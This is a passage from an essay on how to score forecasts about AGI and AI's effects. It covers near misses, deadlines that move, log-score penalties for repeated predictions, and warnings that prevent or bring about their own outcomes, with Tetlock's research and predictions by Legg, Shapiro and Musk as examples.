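Near misses are harder to score, because an assessor who gives credit for one must also lower the score of anyone who predicted the opposite. For example, a model met 82% of Epoch AI's requirements for real work. If that makes a prediction of AGI by the end of 2026 nearly right, it also makes a prediction of "no AGI by 2026" nearly wrong. According to LeCompte, credit for near misses helped Tetlock's worst forecasters catch up, since they had the most misses, but only an implausibly large allowance closed the gap.

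The excuse that "only the timing was off" is weakest when it comes from David Shapiro, who predicted AGI by September 2024. The date was nearly all he had added to the common view that AGI would come eventually. Shane Legg could use the excuse more fairly if AGI came in 2030, because he had put half his probability on dates after 2028.

Excuses do the most harm when they stop people from learning. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. After a failed forecast, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Hedgehogs moved by 80% after a successful one. The reader who should have dropped from 50% to 40% on Legg's view would still be at 48% if they responded like a typical hedgehog.

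Tetlock's results also give a reason to consider a forecaster's settled predictions when judging the open ones. LeCompte reports that people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones. Shapiro's miss in 2024 therefore counts against his later claims, but only a little, because it is a single miss.

### Deadlines that move

In 2025, after September 2024 had passed without AGI, Shapiro wrote, "ASI by 2026 or 2027 confirmed." He had moved the deadline about three years later and replaced AGI with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is harder to achieve. The sentence doesn't mention the earlier date. If an assessor replaced the old prediction with the new one, Shapiro would have no failed prediction.

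Elon Musk's deadlines moved in a similar way. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Stating a fallback is fair, and it makes the end of 2026 the deadline for the 2025 prediction. The 2024 prediction is still scored separately, at the end of 2025.

The losses from repeated predictions should be added together. Suppose somebody says each January that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving that year. After three years without AGI, their log score is 3 × ln(0.2), or −4.8. Somebody who said once that AGI had an 80% chance of arriving within those three years would score ln(0.2), or −1.6. The difference is fair because the first person in effect gave three years without AGI less than a 1% chance.

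Changing a forecast is often right. The median of almost any forecast moves later as time passes without the event, so a change of that kind needs no further justification. In 2011, Legg's even-odds date was roughly 2027. In 2023 it was the end of 2028, and his 2011 probability curve accounts for all of that shift.

Keeping a forecast's date as it approaches can be bolder than moving it. Legg said in 2025 that his forecast now meant "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". At a constant yearly rate, his original forecast implied a chance of about 33% by the end of that year. Staying at 50% raised the rate from 0.134 to about 0.23. He may have always expected a late surge, in which case 46% would have been consistent with his earlier view, or he may have been impressed by the progress since 2023. Both are good reasons, but the 2025 statement is a new forecast.

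### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If a government restricts layoffs after reading that AI will put millions of people out of work, low unemployment doesn't show that the warning was wrong. This defence is easy to abuse, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It is worth considering only if somebody acted on the warning before the deadline and the action could plausibly have prevented the event.

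Few of the 2023 warnings pass that test so far. AI companies ignored the open letter of March 2023 and trained models far more powerful than GPT-4, so the letter probably doesn't explain why AGI hasn't arrived by 2026. Employers don't seem to have heeded the warnings of mass unemployment either. In the first eleven months of 2026, American employers blamed AI for more job cuts than in the previous three years combined.

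Predictions can also help to make themselves come true. Legg told Patel that he formed his views on AGI around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he later co-founded DeepMind. If AGI arrives in 2028, Kurzweil's book may be a small part of the reason. Legg found DeepMind's effect very hard to reason about, but thought it had perhaps sped up progress a bit and that much of the same work would have happened before long anyway.

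Some warnings shouldn't be judged mainly on accuracy. Nassim Taleb and colleagues criticised Tetlock's forecasting tournaments for neglecting rare disasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that tournaments are meant to predict events with few false alarms, while Taleb's approach is meant to alert people to risks that threaten a whole system, even if many of the alarms are false.

Suppose preparing for mass unemployment costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of harm if it comes. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 5%. At a 10% chance, nine out of ten such warnings would be false alarms, but all ten would still have been worth heeding. The person giving the warning has to say that the chance is about 10%, though. Someone who said mass unemployment would "definitely" come can't claim after the deadline that they were only recommending a precaution.
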